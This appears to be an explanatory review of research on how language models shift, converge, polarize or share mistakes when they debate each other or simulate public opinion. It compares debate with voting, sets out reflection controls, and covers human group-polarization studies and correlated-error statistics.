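# Polarization and drift toward extreme positions when language models argue with each other

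## What happens when language models argue, and what counts as polarization?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers increasingly have several models discuss a question before answering it, in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. Social scientists run larger groups in which each model plays a member of the public, and they watch how opinions change as the models exchange messages.

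Models in both settings change their answers as the discussion goes on. They often end up agreeing, though the answer they agree on may be wrong. A group that mildly favoured one side at the start may favour it strongly at the end, and some groups move toward a particular political or moral pole regardless of where they started. Writers use "polarization" for several of these changes. Because the changes have different causes and need different measurements, it helps to separate them before looking at results.

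### Multi-agent debate

Most work on multi-agent debate adapts a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023). A program gives several copies of one model the same question. In the first round, each copy writes out its reasoning and an answer without seeing the others. The program then adds the other copies' responses to each copy's conversation and asks for an updated answer that takes them into account. It can repeat this step for any number of rounds, passing on the newest responses each time, and at the end it takes the answer that most copies hold. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies for two rounds, because each extra copy and round takes more computation.

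One of their arithmetic problems concerns a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 (175 + 140 + 280). One copy answered 225 and another 595, and the exchange gave the first copy a full worked solution to compare with its own. The procedure doesn't make the copies take opposite sides, so if they agree at the start, each reads its own conclusion in different words. Du and colleagues found that the copies tended to converge, sometimes on a wrong answer.

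The rules of such a discussion (who sees what, how many rounds there are, how the group reaches its verdict) are its protocol, and protocols vary a good deal. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model answer independently and then go through three rounds of exchange, or twelve in the longer runs. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used five copies of GPT-4o and a single exchange. In one version the copies saw only which options the others had chosen, and in another they also saw the reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) used groups of ten, in which each member read the responses of the other nine over three rounds.

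Du and colleagues distinguish their procedure from an older proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, also called debate, in which models argue opposing sides to persuade a judge. Multi-agent debate, like opinion simulation, has no judge, and the result comes from the arguing models' own answers.

### Opinion simulation

Computer models of public opinion are much older than language models. Most of them represent each person as a number, and everything that person says as a number too. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* that such models leave out the reasons people give each other, and so do not capture argument at all. Simulations that use language models can include those reasons.

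Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, built an early example with ten models. Each received a persona, a short description of a person to play, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and political leaning. The persona also included a starting opinion on a claim, such as that global warming is a conspiracy by governments. At each of 100 steps, the program drew two personas at random. One wrote a tweet about the claim, and the other read it and described its reaction, which a separate language model converted into a score from -2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). Both stored the encounter in memory, which shaped what they wrote later.

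The network in such an experiment defines which models can reach which others. Chuang and colleagues let every model meet every other, which is convenient but not very realistic as a model of society. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes artificial networks with more restricted contact. Before posting, a model reads up to ten posts drawn at random from the neighbours who influence it and writes a short private justification. Opinions are scored from -1 to +1 in steps of 0.5.

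Chuang and colleagues summarize a population's final opinions with two numbers. They call the average "bias" and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the opinions are spread, "diversity." A researcher needs both to describe where the population ends up.

### Five outcomes of a discussion

Suppose five members rate a proposal on a scale from -3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), with 0 as the neutral point. Before discussion their ratings are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2.

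| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | (start) |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | plain convergence |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | group polarization |
| -3, -3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.6 | 3.29 | splitting |

In plain convergence, members' opinions move closer together and the average stays where it was. In group polarization, the average moves further toward the side the group already favoured. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) makes this measurable by requiring that all members start on one side of the neutral point and that their mean lie further from that point after discussion. (Some experimenters accept a member at exactly 0 as belonging to either side.) Splitting, the everyday sense of polarization, is the division of a population into two opposed camps. The mean alone can make splitting look like moderation,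 as in the table, where it falls from 1.2 to 0.6 while the group splits.

The usual starting point for modelling convergence is a rule that Assaad and colleagues trace to the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each member's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t), where the weights w_ij for each member i add up to 1.

With equal weights, all five members land on 1.2 after one step. Gabbay notes that most rules of this family also leave the mean unchanged, so long as any two members influence each other equally. To produce group polarization, a modeller has to break that symmetry, usually by giving extreme members more influence. If everyone counts the two members at 2 twice, the group settles at 10/7, or about 1.43. But an average cannot fall outside the range of its inputs. No choice of weights could take the five members to a unanimous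 3 or to the two camps in the last row. Those outcomes require something besides averaging, such as an argument that some members had not considered or a tendency to move away from opponents.

Directional drift is movement toward one particular pole wherever the group began. It can't be identified from a single group, because five members whose average rises from 1.2 to 2 might be strengthening their own leaning or might be moving toward the positive pole regardless of where they started. A mirror-image group that starts at 0, -1, -1, -2 and -2 can distinguish the two. Group polarization would move its average toward -2, whereas drift toward the positive pole would raise it. Chuang and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which all ten personas began with a strong belief that global warming is a hoax, a score of +2, so nobody initially held the opposing view. The group still finished at an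 average of -1.3, well on the way to firm rejection of that claim. Neither averaging nor group polarization can explain this shift, which came from the underlying model's leaning toward the scientific consensus whatever persona it was playing.

A shared error is a wrong answer that all or most members hold, and identifying one requires an answer key. If the five ratings expressed confidence in an invalid proof, the group would share an error whether it converged on 1.2 or polarized to 2. If the ratings concerned the justice of a tax, there would be no answer key. An experimenter could still measure where the ratings ended up and how spread out they were, but judging whether the group was wrong would require moral or political argument.

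Researchers who study human deliberation make some of the same distinctions. *Deliberative Distortions?* separates homogenization, or convergence, from polarization, and adds a third category: movement toward the views of a group's socially advantaged members.

A change in the mean also doesn't show who moved. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, reviewed human experiments and argued that many reported shifts come from a minority crossing over to the majority. For example, ratings of -1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a mean of 1.4. If the lone dissenter switches to 2, the mean rises to 2, although no member of the majority has become more extreme. The definition that requires everyone to start on the same side excludes this case, but studies that report only a change in the mean often don't.

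### Group polarization among people

Psychologists first knew the effect as the "risky shift". In 1961, James Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas, each a choice between a safe option and a risky one with a better payoff. In one, a man with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to state the lowest chance of the company's success at which he should go. They answered alone, then reached a unanimous answer in a group, then answered privately again. According to *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999), twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward risk. Of the final private answers, 39% were riskier than the first ones, 16% were more cautious, and the rest were unchanged.

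This attracted a lot of attention because committees were supposed to be cautious. But later experimenters found dilemmas that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry and whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. In both sorts of dilemma, groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and moved most when they leaned strongly. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes in 1969. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, describe how French students who liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans held both attitudes more strongly after talking. They count more than 200 studies that had by then found the effect in groups whose members shared an inclination. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, a group with a median of 6 on a scale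 from 0 to 8 will usually settle on 7, and a group with a median of 3 will usually settle on 2.

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, called this a law and considered what it might mean for juries, courts and legislatures. He also noted an exception in the deliberative polls of the political scientist James Fishkin, who gives mixed groups of citizens briefing materials on each issue and finds no systematic polarization. Sunstein attributes the difference to the materials, since in the classic experiments every argument came from the participants. The deliberative polls re-examined in *DeliberationBench* (2026) even narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican.

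That fits persuasive arguments theory, one of the two main explanations. Any issue has a pool of arguments for and against, and each person knows only some of them. People who lean the same way mostly voice arguments for that side, so each member hears new reasons, nearly all for the view the group already favoured. Brauer and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which people polarized after reading new arguments without learning anyone else's position.

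According to social comparison theory, group members want to be seen as somewhat better than average on whatever the group values, such as boldness or commitment to a cause. When they learn that others are as bold as they are, they take a more extreme position to stay above average, which shifts the average too. This theory also has direct evidence, since just seeing the distribution of other people's positions can polarize people who never hear an argument.

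The theories make different predictions about a group that is evenly divided. Comparison should drive the two halves apart as each tries to impress its own side, whereas an exchange of arguments should bring them together because each half hears reasons it lacked. The experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* placed 455 students in evenly divided groups, and the halves moved strongly toward each other. That favours the argument theory, and *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* calls comparison neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. Other psychologists held that both processes operate, with comparison motivating people to shift and arguments making the shift easier.

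A later experiment suggests that both accounts are incomplete. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, had groups of three discuss bets on American football games. The members of each group had all picked the same side of the bet, so both theories predict higher stakes after discussion. Groups that backed the favourite raised their stakes, but groups that backed the underdog showed no systematic rise. The researchers attribute this to people arguing about who would win, not how much to bet. Someone who stakes $4 on the favourite and someone who stakes $7 may be almost equally sure of the win, while someone who stakes nothing is much less sure. The two bigger bettors are therefore close in opinion, so they form a majority and draw the third towards their position. Among underdog bettors, the gaps in confidence were more even,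 and no such majority formed at the high end.

Whether any of this applies to language models has to be tested. A model has no obvious reputation to protect, and copies of one model draw on much the same arguments. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), telling models to favour arguments they had not heard before did not reliably make their shifts larger.

### Why a changed answer does not prove influence

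Both explanations of polarization in human groups attribute it to what members hear from each other. Brauer and colleagues suspected that what members say also contributes. They put 140 students in 35 like-minded groups of four and had them meet in pairs for one-minute exchanges. A fixed schedule made the number of times a student stated a view on an issue (from zero to six) almost independent of how often that student heard others' views on it. Repeatedly stating a view made attitudes more extreme by itself. A second study found that the effect was stronger when members took up one another's arguments, so interaction also mattered. But someone who only compared attitudes before and after a discussion would have attributed all of the change to persuasion.

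Experiments on models can also mistake the effect of reconsidering for the effect of discussion. Hao and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of academic knowledge, and analyzed the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed and for which there were complete records. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions. The copies changed 51% of their answers when they saw the others' choices and reasoning, 47% when they saw only the choices, and 37% when they reconsidered without seeing anything from the others. One would expect a model to waver on such contested questions, but these are also the questions on which debate is supposed to help. Most of the change that a reader of the transcripts might attribute to discussion also occurs without it.

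The remedy is a reflection control. In Batra and colleagues' version, each model answers the same questions for the same number of rounds and receives the same messages as in the debate, but with the other models' responses removed. They report every effect of debate as a difference from this run. The comparison also works on value questions, because it measures only whether reading others' responses moved the answer more than reconsidering alone did. Du and colleagues had already compared their groups with a single model that reflected on its own answer, but a matched control runs every member of the group alone.

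The wording of the control affects how many answers change. When Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answer on another test and asked again, 9% of answers changed; when they explicitly asked it to reconsider, 17% changed. A control with milder wording than the debate would therefore make the other members look more influential than they were. Models also differ in how often they change their answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of disputed answers that changed under reflection alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a baseline from one model can't be used for another. A debate and a control with the same number of rounds can also use different amounts of text. On one set of arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus*, a debate used about 22,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, compared with 12,500 for isolated self-correction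 and 1,800 for a single model.

With the control in place, Hao and colleagues could isolate something close to conformity, which is adopting an answer because others hold it rather than because of their reasons. Of the 3,277 cases in which a copy had kept its answer under reflection, there were 960 (29%) in which it switched to another member's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen. In another 487, it switched only after reading their reasoning. Conformity in this sense can be reasonable, since other members' answers are some evidence, and 349 of the 960 switches went from a wrong answer to the right one. But it also affects how strongly agreement supports an answer. Batra and colleagues point out that three models agreeing after a debate may amount to three pieces of evidence or to one decision that the other two copied.

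The equivalent check for opinion simulations is to run each persona without interaction. Chuang and colleagues had each persona report its opinion ten times without reading any tweets, and in a further run they asked the model the question without a persona. The isolated personas still tended to move toward the accepted truth, much as they had when interacting.

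## When does argument between models correct a wrong answer?

Early studies of multi-agent debate reported that it made models more accurate. Du and colleagues found gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning, and other researchers soon reported more truthful answers, better translation and better negotiation, as Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) recount in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. But unlike a lone model, a group that debates and then votes produces several answers, and its members read each other's reasoning. Either difference could account for the gain, and producing several answers takes much less computation than debate.

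### Debate compared with a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by comparing the majority of the members' first answers with the majority after discussion. Each group had five copies of a small open model. The seven tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Averaged over the seven tests, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1%, a vote of five scored 76.9%, and the best of nine debate arrangements scored 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, one copy scored 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and the best debate arrangement 69.9%.

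Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate came from mathematics. Voting solved 99% of the arithmetic problems, while debate solved 76% after two rounds in which every copy read all the others. On other tests the differences were small and sometimes favoured debate, which scored 80.5% against 79.4% in medicine, a difference of three questions out of 272. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the tests, voting and debate were never more than about 1.5 points apart. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2024 report by Smit and colleagues that debate often failed to beat simpler ways of combining answers.

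Some of the earlier evidence for debate may come from a scoring problem. A program picks the final answer out of each model's text, and it can miss a right answer in an unexpected format. Choi and colleagues measured accuracy on school mathematics using the extraction method from Du and colleagues, and got 75.3% for debate and 67.0% for voting. When they told every copy of the model to put its answer in a fixed format, they got 88.7% for debate and 94.0% for voting.

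Voting works so well because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If five members are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

If 25 models answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time. But voting also reinforces an error when most of the models tend to make it. If each is right only 40% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the majority is right 31.7% of the time with five models and about 15% with 25.

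Having more wrong options makes it easier for a vote to pick the right answer, which only has to be the most common one. If each member of a group of five is right 40% of the time and otherwise equally likely to choose any of three wrong options, the vote is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the right answer is each member's single most likely one. Their guarantee applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² members, where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and its nearest rival. That is more than 100 members in this example, so the direct calculation is more useful for a group of five. These figures assume that members err independently, which copies of one model often don't.

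### Why an exchange of answers can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues use a model of how members update their beliefs to explain why debate contributes little. Each member assigns a weight to every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that it will give that answer. A member with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one therefore gives the right answer 60% of the time.

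In each round a member reads n answers and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. Call the member's total weight S, its belief in the right answer p, and the average belief of the members it reads p̄. It already has weight S·p on the right answer, and it can expect n·p̄ of the answers it reads to be right. So its expected new belief is

(S·p + n·p̄) / (S + n).

If the other members are on average as likely to be right as the member itself, then p̄ = p and the expression reduces to p. In the example, five answers that are each right with probability 0.6 add an average of 3 to the count for the right answer, and (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) is again 0.6. A single round can still change the belief, which rises to 0.7 if four of the five answers are right and falls to 0.4 if only one is. These gains and losses balance on average, so the belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next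 value equals its present value.

The condition p̄ = p holds for identical copies that all read each other, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. It also holds for a member that reads only its own earlier answers. In other networks it can fail for individual members. Choi and colleagues describe four copies in a ring, each reading itself and its two neighbours, where only one copy starts with the right answer. After one round, the copy opposite it has a belief of 0.2 in the right answer and both its neighbours have 0.4, so its expected belief in that answer rises in the next round.

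Discussion before a vote can make the vote slightly less accurate. In the five-member example, everyone adds the same five answers, so after one round all five hold the same belief, shifted up or down by chance. Averaged over the possible outcomes, a vote taken then is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% before the discussion. Each member is as accurate as before, but their answers are no longer independent.

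To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual members over five rounds. For Qwen, it moved by about a point or less on four of the seven tests, fell by four to five points on the two mathematical tests, and fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. They also replayed single rounds of the logic test with two models, five times from the same starting point, and the average result was always within about two points of where the round began.

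That fits fairly well, with two reservations. The average would also stay flat if corrections and new mistakes balanced, even if members were weighing reasons rather than following the majority. The record also seems to start too late to show the largest change. Lone copies of Qwen solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, but members averaged 54% in the first recorded round of debate.

Groups often had the right answer and then lost it. In one variant, Choi and colleagues locked a member's answer once it was right, so later messages couldn't change it. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires an answer key, so they also tried two rules that rely on the majority answer instead. In one, a member keeps any answer that matches the previous round's majority. In the other, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. These rules raised Qwen's average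 accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to between 75% and 76%, still a little below the plain vote.

### Groups of unequal ability

When members differ in ability, the same formula moves each of them towards the others' average, so weaker members gain and stronger ones lose. If a member with a belief of 0.6 reads five answers from members who are right 80% of the time, its belief rises to 0.7 on average. If the others are right only 40% of the time, its belief falls to 0.5 on average.

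Wynn and colleagues tested such groups, each with three members drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests and debated for two rounds, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of questions that the majority of each group answered correctly before and after debate, for six of the ten groups.

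| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
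| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of ten groups and three tests. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but all ten groups got worse on common sense, and the largest losses were in groups with a Mistral member. Results were better on school mathematics, where six of the ten groups improved.

The formula would predict that a strong model gives way to two weaker ones. But it can't explain why three copies of Mistral lost nine points on MMLU, since identical copies should on average keep the same score. Either wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones, or the model performed worse with the longer prompt. Wynn and colleagues counted more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it, and models that kept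 such an answer in the first round often gave it up in the second.

The researchers suspected that the models were being agreeable, so they told each one that it would receive a fixed payoff for a correct answer and should maximize its total. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them. The experiment had no control in which models reconsidered their answers without arguing, so some models may have abandoned right answers simply because they were reconsidering.

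### What gives the right answer an advantage

In the counting model a guess and a proof both add 1 to an answer's weight. Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a rival theorem in which replies can carry different weights. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Hu and colleagues suppose that a model answers by way of some underlying reading of the problem, which they call a latent concept and write as θ. After a model has seen the question x and the replies z₁ to zₙ, the weight it gives to each reading is proportional to

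P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

A reply counts for more if it would be very unlikely under any other reading. Suppose a model considers a right and a wrong reading equally plausible and is then given replies from five members. Four replies are wrong, and each is twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. The fifth is a full derivation that is fifty times as likely under the right reading. The odds are then 50 to 16 for the right reading, a probability of about 76%. If the fifth reply were only a number, twice as likely under the right reading, the odds would be 2 to 16, a probability of about 11%.

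The theorem's two main assumptions are that a model's reply depends only on its reading of the problem, and that at least one first reply (a "correct seed") fits the true reading better than any other reading. Under these assumptions, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without a correct seed. Under some further regularity conditions, the debate's final answer is also more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers.

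Yoa and colleagues point out that the two theorems are compatible because they cover different situations: debate changes nothing on average when members are interchangeable, and it helps when one member has a better reply to offer. The finding that debate helps is weaker than it may sound. Its first part compares a group that has a good reply with a group that has none, and does not show that accuracy rises from one round to the next. The multiplication also treats every reply as separate evidence, so a misconception repeated by three copies is counted three times. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula to explain how correlated replies can entrench a shared mistake.

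#### Confidence that tracks correctness

Counting confident answers for more can give the right answer an advantage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that if confident answers are more often right, weighting answers by confidence raises the expected belief in the right answer. For example, right answers might count as 1 and wrong ones as 0.5, because the members who are wrong are less sure. The earlier member with weights 3 and 2 would then see its expected belief rise from 0.6 to about 0.66 after reading five answers. If the members who are wrong are more confident, the expected belief falls.

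Language models often state high confidence when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models with rewards for stating high confidence in right answers, stating low confidence in wrong ones, and ending a debate on the right answer. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.7% after ordinary debate, 90.8% with a vote and 91.0% with confidence-weighted debate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, it scored 33.9%, 33.5% and 35.0% respectively.

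These margins over voting are small, and the voting models had no extra training. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer from a discussion without rewarding them for stating confidence accurately. When Llama models trained with and without this reward both started from varied answers, their scores differed by less than 1.5 points on six of eight tests. Much of Llama's improvement may therefore come from practice at combining answers.

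In a system built by Yoa and colleagues, one model answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only when its confidence is low. They measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. On competition mathematics, answers with a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, and answers below 0.5 were right 50.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system solved 87.2% of the problems using about 1,100 tokens each. A vote of seven solved 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a three-member debate solved 74.8% with 11,800. On a harder set of problems, however, GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with voting.

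#### Varied starting answers

Copies of one model often give the same answer, which leaves them nothing to debate. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, five copies of Qwen gave an average of 1.45 different answers per question. The researchers therefore drew ten answers to each question and started the debate with the five that included the most distinct answers. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

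Selecting for variety doesn't break the martingale, since members still count answers as before, but it changes where they start and makes Hu and colleagues' correct seed more likely. It can also weaken a correct majority. If eight of the ten answers are A, one is B and one is C, the varied group contains three As, a B and a C. This helps if C is right, but it lowers A's share from 80% to 60%, which hurts if A is right. Selecting for variety should therefore help mainly on hard questions, where the most common answer is often wrong. The results fit this only loosely. Qwen's score on formal logic rose to 58.7%, against 54.8% for a vote, but on MMLU as a whole both models did worse than a vote by more than two points. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was positive but tiny (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

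#### Training in critique

A member can also gain by judging what it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for this to the counting model. Besides counting answers, each member examines the arguments and spreads some extra weight over the possible answers. If it puts more of that weight on the right answer than its current belief would, the difference δ is positive, and its expected belief rises by

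δ / (S + C),

where C is all the weight added in the round. Suppose the member with weights 3 and 2 adds 2 units of its own judgment and places 1.8 of them on the right answer. Its belief of 0.6 would have placed 1.2 there, so δ is 0.6. With five answers from the others, the total weight becomes 12 and the expected belief rises to 0.65. In the next round the same quality of judgment adds only about 0.03, because the total weight has grown. A member whose judgment is worse than its existing belief has a negative δ, and loses accuracy by thinking about what it reads.

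To make δ positive, Liu and colleagues had a model solve a mathematics problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions, and rewarded it for then reaching the right answer. This worked best when the two solutions gave the model's most common and second most common answers. They tested groups of five on four sets of competition problems. With ordinary training, a group of Qwen3-8B models scored 54.2% by voting alone, and one round of debate lowered this to 53.6%. With the new training, debate raised the score from 56.7% to 61.6%. Three of the four sets are small (two have only 30 problems), but the new training also increased the gain from debate for the two smaller models. With more rounds, accuracy usually rose and then declined, which fits the shrinking returns in the formula and the growing similarity of the members' answers.

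### Checkable arguments and majority pressure

An argument is easiest to judge when the reader can check it. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles whose characters are knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, or spies, who may do either. In one, Rachel claims that she and Violet have the same role, Violet claims that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia claims that exactly one of those two is telling the truth. Violet's claim is true exactly when Rachel's is, so either both are telling the truth or neither is, and Olivia must be wrong. A model that notices this can give the others a short proof, which they can verify even if none of them would have found it.

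The standard team had three different models, one strong, one middling and one weak. Each model first privately assigned a role to every character. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and each model could revise its view after each discussion. Finally, a majority vote decided each role, and a stronger model broke any ties. The share of puzzles the team solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

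These gains are far larger than any in the multiple-choice experiments, possibly for several reasons. A puzzle's answer can be proved. The models also differ in ability, and the initial vote was poor because weak models could outvote a strong one. On the four-character puzzles, the average model solved 35% alone, twice the rate of the vote. But the gains are measured against the models' first attempts rather than a reflection control, and going through a puzzle one character at a time would probably have helped each model on its own.

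Even when arguments could be checked, models usually failed to overcome a wrong majority. Models that began a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, it was the most strongly associated with solving the puzzle.

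Wu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the members' first answers was by far the strongest predictor of a team's final accuracy. Larger teams did better, and so did teams that began without a clear majority. Neither a second pass through the characters nor showing members each other's confidence had a clear effect. The confidence result fits Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a gain only if confident answers are more often right, and these models had not been trained to meet that condition.

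### When members know different things

In the experiments so far, every member had the same question and the same facts, which limits what a discussion can add. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and an expert and debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Debate did not consistently help or hurt. Assigning different roles did not give the copies any new sources to draw on.

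Discussion has a clearer purpose when members know different facts. For example, suppose a group of four is choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of candidate A. There are also four points in favour of candidate B, but each member knows a different one. Each member therefore knows two points for A and one for B, so without discussion they all vote for A, even though the combined facts favour B by four to two. Adding more voters can't fix this, and exchanging answers without reasons would only make everyone surer of A. The members have to tell each other the facts they know to see that B is the stronger candidate.

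In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that every group member knows point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that members hold separately. Human groups often fail at this because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test with Claude models. Groups of four discussed choices in hiring, investment and property buying and then voted, in 400 trials per model. A single model given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, the best performer, chose correctly in about 85% of trials. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from chance. Even after discussion, they usually chose the option favored by the misleading shared facts.

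This failure differs from losing a right answer under pressure, because possibly no member had the right answer at the start. A member has to recognize that its own fact matters and say so, and the others have to give that one report more weight than an apparent consensus. Trusting a single report is also risky, because it may be false. In a separate test, Anthropic had a model choose between options using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the liar by its contradictions. When the lies were frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Making a model more suspicious of every report would help it against the lying scout, but it would also make it more likely to dismiss the one colleague who has the deciding fact.

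## Why do models come to agree on the same mistake?

Models can share a mistake before they interact because they learned from similar material. They can also start with different answers and talk each other into a wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes a similar distinction for human voters. People who never influence one another still make correlated errors if they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods, and deliberation adds direct influence. Comparing models' independent answers reveals the first kind of shared error, but measuring the second requires comparing debate with reflection.

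### Mistakes that models share before they talk

If two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong and choose at random among its three wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 such questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60% of the time. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

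Models may agree on the same mistake because the questions that good models still miss tend to have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

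*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error in Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities one can't look up. One model's repeated estimates scattered independently around its usual answer, so averaging them cancels the scatter. But averaging can't correct an error in the usual answer, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty estimates were only as informative as 1.65 independent ones.

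### The effective number of votes

The figure of 1.65 is an effective number of votes: how many independent voters would carry as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance

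σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent errors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between votes, r, is 0, all k votes count in full, and if r is 1, the whole group counts as one vote. As k grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1/r, so a correlation of 0.5 limits even a huge group to two effective votes.

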